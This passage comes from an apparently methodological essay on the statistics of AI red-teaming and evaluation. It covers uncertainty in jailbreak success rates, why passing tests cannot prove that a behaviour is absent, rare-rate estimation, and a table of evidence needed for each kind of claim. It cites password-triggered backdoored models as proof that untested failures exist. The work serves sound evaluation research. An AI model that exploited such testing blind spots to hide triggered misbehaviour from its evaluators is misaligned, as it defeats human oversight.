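Clark's remedy was to combine two tests, one of whether the difference holds across people (F₁) and one of whether it holds across words (F₂):

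min F′ = F₁ · F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

The result is always smaller than either test alone. With F₁ = 12 and F₂ = 6 it is 4.

Some replies accepted the problem but thought the proposed correction too strict. Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ misses real effects when the words differ little from one another. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that researchers rarely draw their words at random. As Schuurman (2011) summarizes the argument, they match the words in the two groups for things like length, or use every word in every condition, and careful matching removes most of the bias. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* adds that a researcher who cares only about the materials used can treat them as fixed, but the conclusion then applies only to those materials. Many researchers now use mixed models, which treat both people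 and materials as samples. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* uses them for logic puzzles because its conclusions are meant to cover all puzzles of a type.

Suppose a red-teamer collects 1,000 replies to each of 20 jailbreaks. If the jailbreaks' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average for jailbreaks of this sort is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Treating all 20,000 replies as independent would wrongly put the uncertainty at less than one point. To reduce the 13-point uncertainty, the red-teamer needs more jailbreaks rather than more replies to each.

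The replies to Clark apply here too. Running the same 20 jailbreaks on two models is a form of matching, so it compares the models fairly on those 20. It gives weaker support to a claim about jailbreaks in general, because one model may happen to be weak against these particular ones. Mixed-effects models don't justify generalizing from an optimized exemplar either, because they assume that the materials resemble a random sample, and the search selected this exemplar for its score.

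Using more exemplars helps, but even a large collection can be unrepresentative. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often jailbreaks occur across many users. It starts from public lists of harmful requests and notes that one well-known list has only about 200. Even after adding variants to reach about 2,000, it judges the collection too narrow to represent real use, so it leaves the reader to set the share of hostile users.

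### Why clean tests don't add up to absence

If a model passes a million tests, a second model could give the same answers to all of them and still misbehave on one other prompt. The tests can't distinguish the two, and the password-triggered models in *ContextBench* show that models like the second exist. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts, so almost all of them will never be tested.

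Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that a clean test, however long, gives no degree of confidence that a program is free of faults. Böhme himself thinks testing can show the absence of faults with a certain likelihood. They disagree less than it seems, because his likelihood is the chance that the next input will pass. A program can have a failure rate of one in a billion and still contain a fault that somebody will eventually trigger.

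Small rates are hard to estimate to within a small fraction of their true value. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a 2019 proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that nobody can reliably do this for the missing mass (the total probability of the kinds not yet seen) without assumptions about how common the rare kinds are. This doesn't contradict the guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, which limits the error in percentage points. An estimate of zero may be within a percentage point of the truth and still be useless to someone who needs to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

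A finite set of tests can establish a claim of absence if the search space is small enough or the score is known to change slowly enough. If an input has only 16 pixels, each black or white, a tester can try all 65,536 images. If she knows how quickly the score can change, she can also work out how high it could get between tests. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, the score can't rise by more than 2 per unit, and 11 evenly spaced tests all score 0.6 or less. No point is more than 0.05 from a test, so no score can exceed 0.7. But the same spacing takes about 26 billion tests for an input of ten numbers, and a color photograph can have 150,528. For inputs of that size, a claim of absence needs a proof about the network itself, or must be limited to what a particular search would have found.

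### Requirements for each claim

In this table, q is the share of starting points from which a search reaches a given peak, n is the number of independent draws, f₁ is the number of kinds seen once, and f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice.

| Claim | Exemplars needed | How to obtain them | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** the behavior can occur | One | Any search | The exact input and settings, how often it works when repeated, and who checked the result |
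| **Worst case:** nothing scores much higher | About 3/q starts for a 95% chance of reaching the peak | Independent, varied starts and more than one search method | The number and length of the searches, the penalty, and the scores from all starts |
| **Description:** this is what triggers it | Several of each kind, plus about 100 inputs that fit the description to estimate precision within ten points | Inputs from the whole range of responses and from several datasets | Recall, precision, the datasets, and any activating inputs that don't fit |
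| **Variety:** few kinds are missing | Enough to make f₁/n small, with a margin for error | A frozen search with many separate seeds | n, f₁, f₂, the number of seeds, and the rule for telling kinds apart |
| **Rate:** it happens this often | 3/p clean trials to show a rate below p, or about 750 draws to estimate a 2% rate within one point | Random draws from the population in the claim | The population, the counts, the interval, and the effective sample size |
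| **Absence:** it never happens | No number is enough by itself | An exhaustive test or a proof, or else searches that can find planted faults | The inputs covered, the assumptions, and the share of planted faults found |
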